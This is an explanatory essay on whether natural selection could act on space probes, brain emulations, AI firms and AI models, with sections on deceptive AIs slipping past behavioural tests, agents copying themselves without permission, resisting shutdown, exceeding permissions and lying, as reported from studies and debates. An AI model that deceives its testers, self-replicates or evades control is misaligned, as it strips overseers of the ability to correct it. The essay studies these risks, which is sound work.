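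Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that probes would wear out over the generations even if their software never changed. Worn or inaccurate tools make slightly worse tools, which make still worse ones. Biologists had considered the same problem in cells, because ribosomes make the proteins for new ribosomes. They found that quality collapses if accuracy is below a threshold and otherwise levels off. This threshold applies to errors in the machinery that carries out the instructions, unlike Eigen's, which applies to errors in the instructions themselves.

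In Kowald's simple model, each generation of probes works 95% as well as the one before, and a probe that falls to 10% of the original quality can't reproduce. Since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.10, the line ends after 45 generations. With stars five light years apart, the probes can travel at most 225 light years. They also slow down as they deteriorate, taking 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100.

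Builders could avoid this by making the probes copy themselves more accurately, but Kowald thinks they wouldn't bother. Extra accuracy needs more equipment and time, and the builders would be dead long before their probes reached distant stars. This is plausible for most civilisations, but a solution to the Fermi paradox has to cover all of them, and a single civilisation that wanted its probes to last could fill the galaxy with them.

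The model also gives every probe the same rate of decline. If some lines lost only 1% per generation, and their offspring tended to inherit that accuracy, they would last for 229 generations and travel more than 1,100 light years. The probes furthest from home would then be the most accurate. Whether selection could push accuracy over the threshold would depend on how much variation there was, and Kowald's model doesn't include any.

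Designers may also do better than he expects. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) points out that evolution produced protections against harmful mutations without foresight, so engineers could probably protect their probes at least as well.

### Predators among the probes

Another proposed solution is that some probes mutate into predators. Taking another probe apart may be the easiest way to get materials for a copy, so predators might leave too few of the others for us to notice. Forgan tested this with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. He placed predator and prey probes on a network of 500 stars and let both travel between neighbouring stars.

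At each star, leaving travel aside, the number of predators P changes at the rate

bRP − dP

where R is the number of prey, b measures how well predators turn prey into new predators, and d is the rate at which predators die. Predator numbers are steady when R = d/b. Below that, predators starve faster than they reproduce, and the prey recover. In one of Forgan's set-ups, each star has room for 20,000 prey, and d/b works out at 1,000. By these equations, about 1,000 prey and 430 predators remain at each star, or half a million prey across the network. Other settings produced lasting cycles instead of steady numbers, but large numbers of prey persisted. Forgan concluded that predators don't solve the Fermi paradox.

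The exact numbers depend on unknown rates. If predators were 100 times as efficient, only ten prey would remain per star, few enough that chance could wipe them out at some stars. These equations can't show such chance extinctions.

Predators would also struggle to catch the probes at the frontier. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) notes that predators must stop to reproduce too. A predator that appears after the expansion has begun therefore starts behind, and its descendants occupy a smaller region than the prey.

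The predators in Forgan's model are present from the start and never change, so the model describes the ecology of probes but not their evolution. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers what would happen if mutation kept producing new predators. Probes would need to recognise their own kind to avoid eating it. If designers linked this ability to the probes' search for materials, a single mutation might affect both. The paper speculates that many improved species of probe could eventually evolve.

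Predation would weaken Yudkowsky's argument about generations. He assumes that the machines stop reproducing when they have used up all the material, but predators would free material by destroying other machines, so reproduction could continue for millions of years. The machines would still need heritable variation, which encrypted instructions would largely prevent.

### The race for new stars

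Selection could also shape colonisation without predators. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonists differ in their values or can change them, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first keeps it. Each colony uses its star's resources to launch "seeds", which found new colonies. It can build many seeds that each use few resources, or fewer, faster ones.

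Suppose one colony launches 1,000 slow seeds, and a tenth of them survive to found 100 colonies. Another uses the same resources to launch 100 faster seeds, and only one survives. The slow type has far more offspring, but the fast type reaches the new stars first. Over 100,000 light years, a type that averages 1% faster will get 1,000 light years ahead.

Hanson works out how far this goes by looking at the leading edge. If colonies there averaged more than one surviving offspring, a variant could trade some of them for speed and pull ahead. The leading edge is therefore stable only when colonies average one surviving offspring each and no type that can sustain itself travels faster. Frontier colonies use almost everything they have to reach the next star, which is the "burning" in Hanson's title.

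In Hanson's model, colonists' behaviour can depend on where they are. A type could race at the frontier and use its resources for something else once it had fallen behind, so selection at the frontier doesn't determine what colonists do everywhere.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, so selection can act over many generations. In an earlier model of Sandberg's, a civilisation uses part of one solar system to send probes directly to every galaxy it can reach. This involves few generations, so selection has much less opportunity to change the colonists along the way.

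Encrypting the probes' instructions would stop each design from changing, but different designs could still compete. If several groups launched different probes, exact copying would preserve the differences between them, and the fastest design would come to dominate the frontier.

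## Could software minds form superorganisms?

Software is easier to copy than a space probe because copying it doesn't require mining raw materials. A whole brain emulation would be a program that models one person's brain in enough detail to behave as that person would. If such programs existed, anyone with spare computers could copy a skilled worker like a file. Human emulations are still hypothetical, but a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom suggested that they might be feasible by the middle of this century.

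Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition among emulations would favour groups of related copies whose members accept deletion when that serves the group. He called these groups superorganisms. His definition is looser than Gardner and Grafen's because it requires only that members be willing to sacrifice themselves.

### What a lineage gains from deletion

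People do their best work for only part of the day. Shulman proposes saving an emulation's state when it is rested and focused, and starting a copy from that saved state whenever a short task comes up. When the copy finishes, the operator deletes it, which frees the computer for the next task.

Suppose an ordinary emulation works 8 hours a day at an average of 70% of its peak performance, the equivalent of 5.6 hours of peak work. The same computer running one fresh copy after another would do 24 hours of peak work, or 4.3 times as much. Shulman guesses that the gain would be severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

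Operators could also improve the template by teaching a million copies in different ways, testing them all, and starting the next round from the best one. This would be cumulative selection with exact copying, although the operators would choose the winners, as Muir did with his hens.

Loyalty can be tested the same way. All copies of a saved mind start with the same motives, so an operator can put some of them through staged temptations, inspect their software, and trust the rest. Experience might later change a copy's values, but a copy that exists for a few hours has little time to change. Regular resets keep the copies alike, much as growing from a single cell keeps an animal's cells alike.

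Identical minds can still have conflicting interests. Shared genes can favour sacrifice among the cells of a body, but two copies of a selfish person would both want the last place in a lifeboat. To avoid this conflict, they would have to care about the same outcome, which copying alone doesn't ensure.

Shulman thinks that some people already hold views that would let them accept the deletion of their copies. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity matters more than personal identity. Someone who agrees might think that deleting a copy made last night is no worse than forgetting a day. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As Shulman notes, the survey didn't ask about copies that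 exist side by side. Other people might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Operators would need few volunteers, since they could copy each one without limit.

### From productivity to dominance

If an emulation can earn more than its computer costs to rent, people will make more copies. The extra copies push wages down and computer rents up until the two are equal. If every emulation then earns 100 a day and pays 100 in rent, a lineage whose members earn 110 on the same machine can offer 105. Ordinary emulations can't pay that, so the more productive lineage gets the computers.

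This could happen much faster than a gene spreads, because a lineage of emulations doesn't have to wait for its children to grow up and can fill as many computers as it can afford. The argument assumes nearly perfect competition. A government could restrict deletion or copying, but Shulman expects that countries without such rules would grow faster and gain power over the rest.

Shulman applies the same reasoning to war. In his example, two powers can each destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but retaliation would destroy 90% of the attacker's members. Self-concerned individuals on the attacking side would face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be no worse than its everyday deletions, provided that it could build new computers and restart its members from saved files. Growing back from 10% takes a little over three doublings, and Shulman considers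 economies that double every few weeks.

But the example has only two powers. If there were a third power of the same size, the attacker would be left with a tenth of its former strength and would face an undamaged rival.

### A population of one

Shulman thinks these pressures could lead to a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces. It could contain many groups with different goals.

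Under a singleton, selection would stop at the top level, because selection between units needs more than one unit. The singleton could also decide what succeeds at lower levels. For example, it could prevent arms races or stop space colonists from devoting nearly all their resources to speed, as they do in Hanson's model.

Loyal copies would make a singleton easier to build. One saved mind could staff an entire police force, with fresh copies replacing each shift. Shulman also describes how two superorganisms that distrust each other could enforce a treaty. Joint teams would inspect both territories and send only short, public messages. Regularly restoring the inspectors to their saved state would stop them from taking secrets home. If more superorganisms joined, such treaties could produce a singleton without a war. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*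 describes a similar safeguard, in which institutions run by AI would keep copies of the original system in several places and reload it to check its successors.

Superorganisms would want this because, when falling slightly behind means ruin, they may have to adopt any change that raises productivity, even one that might alter their values or drive them insane. Shulman fears that unrestrained competition could eventually produce a population with nothing that people today would value.

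Bostrom thought that a singleton was more likely than not, partly because human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into states and international organisations. He also warned that one might last forever. If an ordinary state adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake it, take in its people or set a better example. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to compete with, so its mistakes could not be corrected in this way.

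### Hanson's reply

In his 2011 response on Overcoming Bias, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that minds can share values as easily as Shulman assumes. A large mind could easily store a small file listing its values, but values may not be separate from the rest of the mind. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson points out that teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, while nations achieve much less. Even members with exactly the same values can coordinate badly.

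Frequent resets would keep the copies' values alike, but Hanson thinks they would sacrifice specialisation and innovation. Copies that work at different jobs learn different things, and it may be hard to combine what they know in one mind. The template that is best on average may be worse at every job than the specialist in that job.

Shulman partly answers this by allowing a copy to learn something and then serve as a new template. A lineage could then keep one template for each trade, but it would have to test each template's loyalty. If a test takes 1,000 hours of computing, it adds less than four seconds per copy in a trade with a million copies, but ten hours per copy in a trade with a hundred. Superorganisms may therefore suit large, uniform workforces better than rare specialists.

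Hanson also argues that property, contracts and trade can provide most of the gains. Efficient farmers have long displaced inefficient ones without shared values. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Emulations would need property rights anyway to prevent theft by other lineages, and applying the same rules between copies of one mind would cost little more.

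Contracts seem weakest for short-lived copies, where Shulman expects the largest gains. A copy with an hour to live has no future wages to lose if it works carelessly, and it can't be threatened with deletion that will happen anyway. Whoever controls the computer can enforce the deletion but can't make the copy work carefully. This is a good reason for short-lived copies to share a loyalty, but not for a whole economy to share one, and Hanson is right that Shulman doesn't show why superorganisms would grow so large. Hanson accepts in an addendum that copies of one highly trained emulation might do all the work in some range of tasks, and that they would coordinate a bit better as a result. Shulman's route to a singleton therefore depends mostly on war or treaties between lineages.

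### Companies made of copies

Operators can copy today's AI systems as exactly as they could copy emulations. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company that replaces all its middle managers with copies of an AI chief executive. Employees' aims would no longer differ from the company's, and a central AI would absorb what every copy learned. If merging the copies' knowledge this way works, it would overcome Hanson's objection to a single template.

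The routines that human firms struggle to pass on would be software in an automated firm. Offspring firms could then keep nearly all of a parent firm's advantage, which would largely remove the limit that poor copying places on natural selection among firms.

But accurate inheritance is only one of Yudkowsky's conditions. Exact copies of a firm don't vary, so someone has to introduce changes. If AI managers design the changes carefully, most of the improvement will come from design, and selection will serve as a check on it. If it takes a year to find out whether a new firm is profitable, ten rounds of selection take ten years, even if copying takes only minutes. Some advantages, such as a good location or the trust of existing customers, can't be copied at all.

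There may also be too few firms. Patel draws on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that firms exist because organising work internally can cost less than arranging every task through the market. If AI makes internal organisation cheaper, firms should become larger. A successful company might then add departments instead of founding other companies, much as an aspen grove adds trunks. Patel suggests that the company could give more money and computing power to departments that do well. This would be selection inside the company, by criteria its managers chose.

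Shareholders might also struggle to tell which version deserves copying, because the AI managers would know nearly everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

### Do copies of one model cooperate?

Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again" inside such firms. Experiments with current AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, suggest this won't happen automatically.

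*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine in which every agent ran the same model. One agent managed the project and divided the work among the other eight. In one task they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Their instructions were to write software that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the cost limit allowed treatment for only 14. Staying within the limit therefore meant missing at least half of the cases, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

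Teams chose differently from single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's software caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

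Much of the difference on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it missed patients. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

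This is a problem for Shulman's loyalty tests. An operator could test one copy thoroughly, find its values satisfactory, and still be wrong about how a team of copies will act. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

Being identical can also make agents coordinate badly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to choose between resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Agents with the same information crowded onto the same resource. Groups running a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs. This rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, which gave otherwise identical agents a basis for choosing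 differently, but fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number. Cells in a body similarly have the same genes but specialise in response to different signals. The method didn't work for every model, and Haiku agents all chose the same resource whatever numbers they saw.

Copying a model also doesn't determine what goals its copies will have. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the other copies. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) write in *Worse Together* that agents with incompatible goals can easily end up in a turf war.

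In their own study, they examined milder conflicts, using 77 scenarios in which several users wanted a share of something scarce. They compared a single agent acting for all the users with teams of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
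|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for AI computing | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Time to add code before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the computing budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at least once in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. When agents arranged group meals and trips, the agent placing the order had nearly always been sent the key request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time.

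Some of these failures were easy to fix. Stricter instructions raised Opus 5's clinic result to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. Blocking the agent's orders until it had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents to cooperate instead of relying on prompts. The experiments therefore show how agents behave before anyone has selected or trained them for teamwork, whereas insect colonies have had millions of years of selection for it.

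### People and AI as one unit

A new unit of selection might also combine AI with people. Rainey considers it extremely unlikely that people will ever form colonies like those of insects, because human societies don't produce offspring societies that resemble them. He thinks people and AI could merge much more easily.

If a law required everyone to carry an AI device, and required parents to copy its contents to their children's devices, children would inherit both their parents' genes and their parents' AI. If some pairings of person and AI led to more children than others, the pairings would meet Lewontin's conditions, with the law playing the same role as the reeds in Rainey's pond.

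Rainey acknowledges that parents can pass on hammers too. He thinks AI is different because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two could quickly come to depend on each other.

Selection on such pairs would be slow, however. If one kind of AI gave its users 20% more children, it would take about 25 human generations, or more than 600 years, to spread from 1% of families to half. Children would also probably prefer the newest AI to their parents' old one. If everyone switched to the best system available, AIs would spread between families, and children would no longer resemble their parents in which AI they used. For selection to act on the pairs, the law would have to prevent switching as well as require copying.

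*Autogenic transitions in individuality* examines how such a partnership might begin. In what Rainey calls an autogenic transition, a lineage would make the new part itself instead of joining with another lineage, and parents would gradually come to pass the part on reliably. Rainey warns that people could miss the change because they would still think of the AI as a tool.

Today's large AI models don't fit this pattern. Developers update them centrally, so the models change and persist without having offspring. The models could still affect human evolution by changing the conditions in which people live. If AI systems began to reproduce on their own, they and people could form partnerships like those between microbes and their hosts, though the partners' interests could diverge.

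Companies might become superorganisms before families do. If an AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the AI to a new site, recruit staff there and produce an offspring company much like its parent. Rainey expects that such companies would tend to hire and keep people who follow the AI's routines. This is Patel's copyable firm with human staff, and its generations could be much shorter than human generations.

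Building the AI wouldn't necessarily put people in charge of the result. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey thinks people could end up in the mitochondrion's position.

His co-author Michael Hochberg is less worried. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) quotes him as saying that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but produced more stable forms of life. That stability benefits the whole, though the parts may not share in it. The process depends on AI passing reliably from parent to offspring, so a society that wanted to prevent it could start by keeping people and companies free to replace their AI.

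## Is competition among AI developers natural selection?

When people replace one AI system with a better one, they help some systems to spread and leave others to disappear. If this is natural selection, it matters which traits it favours. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects the wrong ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble old ones, and some spread more than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions.
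2. Competition among companies and among militaries makes this selection strong, and weakens people's efforts to choose safe systems instead.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, people could lose control of their future.

Few would deny that AI systems differ and spread unequally. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, counts any influence of older systems on newer ones as retention, even when developers train a model from scratch but reuse an older model's design or data. Retention in this broad sense is enough for selection to occur, but it doesn't show how much improvement can accumulate. If much of each gain is lost in copying, the total soon levels off, as it does when firms are copied badly.

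To show how competition could favour bad behaviour, Hendrycks imagines companies giving their AI agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, while another must only avoid getting caught. The agent with the looser rule has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. (It will also get caught sometimes, so the result depends on how well the law is enforced and how large the fines are.)

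Hendrycks also argues that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and became more capable but harder to understand. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a system that worked against them, because a system that is hard to understand does a developer little harm until something goes wrong.

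Selection can also produce cooperation, but Hendrycks expects that cooperation to leave people out. Very capable systems would gain little from exchanging favours with us. They would also have more in common with one another than with people, so kin selection and group selection would make them loyal to other AIs. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round here, but the argument works just as well with the correct rule.)

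### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behavior spreads its own information at the expense of humans, whether or not it intends this. An AI that makes sacrifices for other AIs but not for people still counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, similarly describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at humans' expense.

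This definition of selfishness is broad. It includes an AI that does a job cheaply and puts people out of work, and one that helps engineers build better AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. Markets will surely favour some systems like these. But the conclusion is alarming because of systems that deceive people and seek power, and evidence that buyers like cheap automation isn't evidence that they will favour deception. The argument needs a separate reason to expect each dangerous trait.

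Hendrycks argues that a system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and that a system that is hard to switch off will tend to stay in use. How far such traits would spread depends on how often people notice them and how they respond.

### Cowen's demand for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen thought such a drastic conclusion needed a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a model that included two simple ideas, one of which is that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and most people don't want a ruthless assistant.

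Cowen also suggests that people can use contracts that reward an AI for good results, as employers do when they can't watch their staff. If the AI doesn't mind risk, it can bear all the gains and losses from its own work, which gives it every reason to work well. If it dislikes risk, it will shirk to some extent, and if it shirks altogether, people may stop investing in it. Such contracts would work only on a system that wanted the reward.

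A very simple model, offered here only as an illustration, can include people's choices. Suppose a harmful trait makes a system more useful, so that people copy it 1 + a times as often as its rivals. In each round, testers find and discard a fraction d of the systems that have the trait. The trait spreads if

(1 + a)(1 − d) > 1

If the trait makes a system 10% more attractive, testers can stop it from spreading by removing just over 9% of the systems that have it in each round. If it makes a system twice as attractive, they have to remove more than half. Even mediocre testing can therefore hold back a trait with a small advantage. Hendrycks in effect expects competition to make the advantage, a, large and the share removed, d, small, since a developer under pressure may find a problem and release the system anyway. Cowen expects people's preferences to make a small or negative for ruthless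 systems. The model doesn't show which of them is right, but researchers could try to measure both quantities.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. But domestic dogs meet them too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. Breeders often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, so aggression lowered a dog's fitness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, which nobody directs.

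Boudry and Friederich borrow a test from biology, in which a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it escapes that control. By this test AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which reproduced without supervision and competed for resources could become selfish and very dangerous. They also warn that domesticated AI may still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and armies may want lethal AI.

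Hendrycks had anticipated the objection and rejected the distinction between artificial and natural selection. He argued that competition limits developers' choices, so they mostly pick whatever keeps them competitive, even though they may seem to be in charge. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection.

Boudry and Friederich are right that the choice of criteria makes a difference, whatever one calls the process. But breeders don't always get what they want. Selecting the most productive hens in crowded cages may also have selected for aggression. Darwin called breeding that changes animals in ways nobody planned "unconscious selection". An AI company that wants only a productive agent could likewise select for traits it didn't plan.

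Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers who want to fly safely, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. They acknowledge that these industries had strict regulation, liability laws and careful customers, and that AI has a much wider range of uses and its engineers understand it less well. Passengers can also protect themselves by choosing a safe airline, but many of the people harmed by an AI system may never have chosen it.

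A sufficiently intelligent AI might also work out which traits its developers want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need a selfish motive before it would pretend, so deception can't explain where selfishness came from. For the process to be Darwinian, AIs would also have to gradually become more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This seems right as a claim about natural selection but, as they admit, it wouldn't be much comfort if a deceptive AI caused a catastrophe in some other way.

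### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026, *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, challenged the comparison with domestic animals. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry helped to found the study of major transitions in evolution. They use "evolvable AI" to mean AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises without human control.

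Their main worry about the breeder scenario is that people will breed AI for intelligence. Breeding cows for milk or sheep for wool doesn't help the animals escape, but greater intelligence could help an AI get around the people who control it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while breeding AI for intelligence could make it harder to control. An AI might not need to be very intelligent to cause harm, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without having a mind.

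In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that chess programs have become much better than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example shows that skill at a task doesn't produce a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, while companies want agents that can write software, spend money and decide for themselves what to do next. This independence, more than intelligence alone, makes an AI harder to supervise.

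The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and alter the model. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select for systems that hold people's attention, and criminals for systems that evade filters. Boudry answers that dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind, and that a harmful system would still reflect what some person wanted.

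That account fairly assigns blame, but it provides limited protection. If one user in 10,000 breeds for attack, a million users include a hundred such breeders. Software also spreads between lines of descent more easily than a dog's traits do. Boudry and Friederich thought that such borrowing would weaken natural selection by tangling the lineages. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria acquiring genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, without waiting for the right mutation. Borrowing can help a useful trait reach every lineage, even though it makes it harder for one lineage to outcompete the rest.

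### Controls that select for evasion

Müller and colleagues expect that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AI will leave the systems that get past the controls to reproduce, just as antibiotics kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

Suppose that 25 of 100 candidate systems are deceptive. Tests catch 90% of the 20 crude deceivers, but only 10% of the five subtle ones. On average, two crude deceivers and 4.5 subtle ones pass. The share of deceptive systems falls from 25% to 8%, so the tests are useful. But subtle deceivers make up 69% of the deceivers that pass, up from 20% before testing. If the next generation of systems descends from those that passed, the same tests will catch a smaller share of its deceivers.

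One round of this is one-off selection. For evasion to improve beyond what the subtle systems could already do, new variants have to keep appearing and passing on their methods while the tests stay much the same. Boudry expects the tests to improve too. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote, he mentions the exception of early humans, who drove several species of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be in a different position because they would face well-behaved AIs on our side. That assumes the well-behaved AIs are at least roughly as capable as the feral ones.

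### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a shorter version of his reply as a commentary in the same journal in July. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but thought that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. They responded in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

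The arithmetic supports their argument. If a system fails once in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it fails once in 100 million tasks, they need about 300 million. In the simple model above, suppose that one change makes a system 10% more attractive and also causes it to fail catastrophically once in a million tasks. Testers who run 1,000 trials have a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, far below the 9% needed to stop the change from spreading. A system with this change that did 100 million tasks a day would fail catastrophically about 100 times a day.

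In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging AI by its behaviour carries some risk, but points out that breeders have always worked this way. They bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. A hidden fault could do more harm in a model, though, because every copy has it and the model may be running in a million places, while a dog can bite only the people near it. Müller and colleagues may be too pessimistic when they call behavioural testing inevitable, since researchers have made some progress in examining how models work inside.

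Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also cause harm. He blames it for the rejection of nuclear power, which he thinks led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. Like Müller and colleagues, he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission, and regard such copying as a possible route to the ecosystem scenario.

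### What regulators could measure

"Breeder" and "ecosystem" are too vague for a regulator to apply. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking an AI system, along with the software around it, for five properties:

- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later copies.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
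- Some variants do better than others, for example by scoring well, attracting users or evading detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser or rented computers.

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether an AI system can become a lineage, as well as how capable it is. Developers would keep records of descent for every part that can be passed on. They would also have to follow rules such as never letting a system rent its own computing power or deploy itself unsupervised.

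The list is close to Lewontin's, with access to the world added. It would identify systems that could begin to evolve, but not how far they could evolve. To estimate that, regulators would also need to know how faithfully changes pass from copy to copy and how many generations there have been. The proposed thresholds are mostly prohibitions, so a system either breaks one or doesn't. They are therefore easier to enforce than a limit on measured "evolvability", which nobody yet knows how to calculate.

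### Does evolutionary language excuse engineers?

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would rather not use biological metaphors for engineered systems at all. She argues in *Engineering and Responsibility* that the power to engineer something "gives us a different kind of responsibility" from any we have towards true evolution. Identifiable people decide how to train an AI model and whether to sell it. If they say the model evolved, they may seem to have had no choice.

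Edith Penrose made a similar complaint about economists who made the growth of big firms sound natural. Hendrycks criticises people who welcome AI as humanity's natural successor, and he doesn't use evolution as an excuse. But the claim that safe developers will lose to careless ones could discourage a developer from being careful. A good explanation would cover both the competition between companies and the decisions made within them. Competition may explain why careless companies grow, but their managers still decide to be careless, and lawmakers can change what those managers gain from it.

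### Companies, models and running agents

People who say AI is evolving may mean any of three populations. In Hendrycks's argument, the competitive pressure comes mainly from companies, the accurate copying from models, and the very short generations from agents that could alter themselves. No single population clearly has all three properties yet. The entries below are rough.

| Population | What is passed on | Who selects | Generations so far |
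|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Staff, methods, published research | Investors, customers, governments | Two or three |
| Model versions | Code, data, training methods, sometimes weights | Developers, then customers | Dozens at most |
| Running agents | Usually nothing, sometimes prompts, memories or tools | Developers and users | Usually one |

Some AI companies descend from others. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's came from Google. This is far too little descent for selection among companies to build up complex adaptations. Carelessness could still become more common in the industry if careless developers gained customers faster than careful ones. This seems the most plausible form of Hendrycks's worry at present, and it doesn't require AI systems to have selfish traits.

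Models have better heredity, since developers reuse code and data and can copy weights exactly. New models also appear quickly. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models within the month, and planned another for October. But models released so close together may be siblings rather than parent and offspring. Even a new generation every month would give only 120 in ten years, and people would choose the changes each time.

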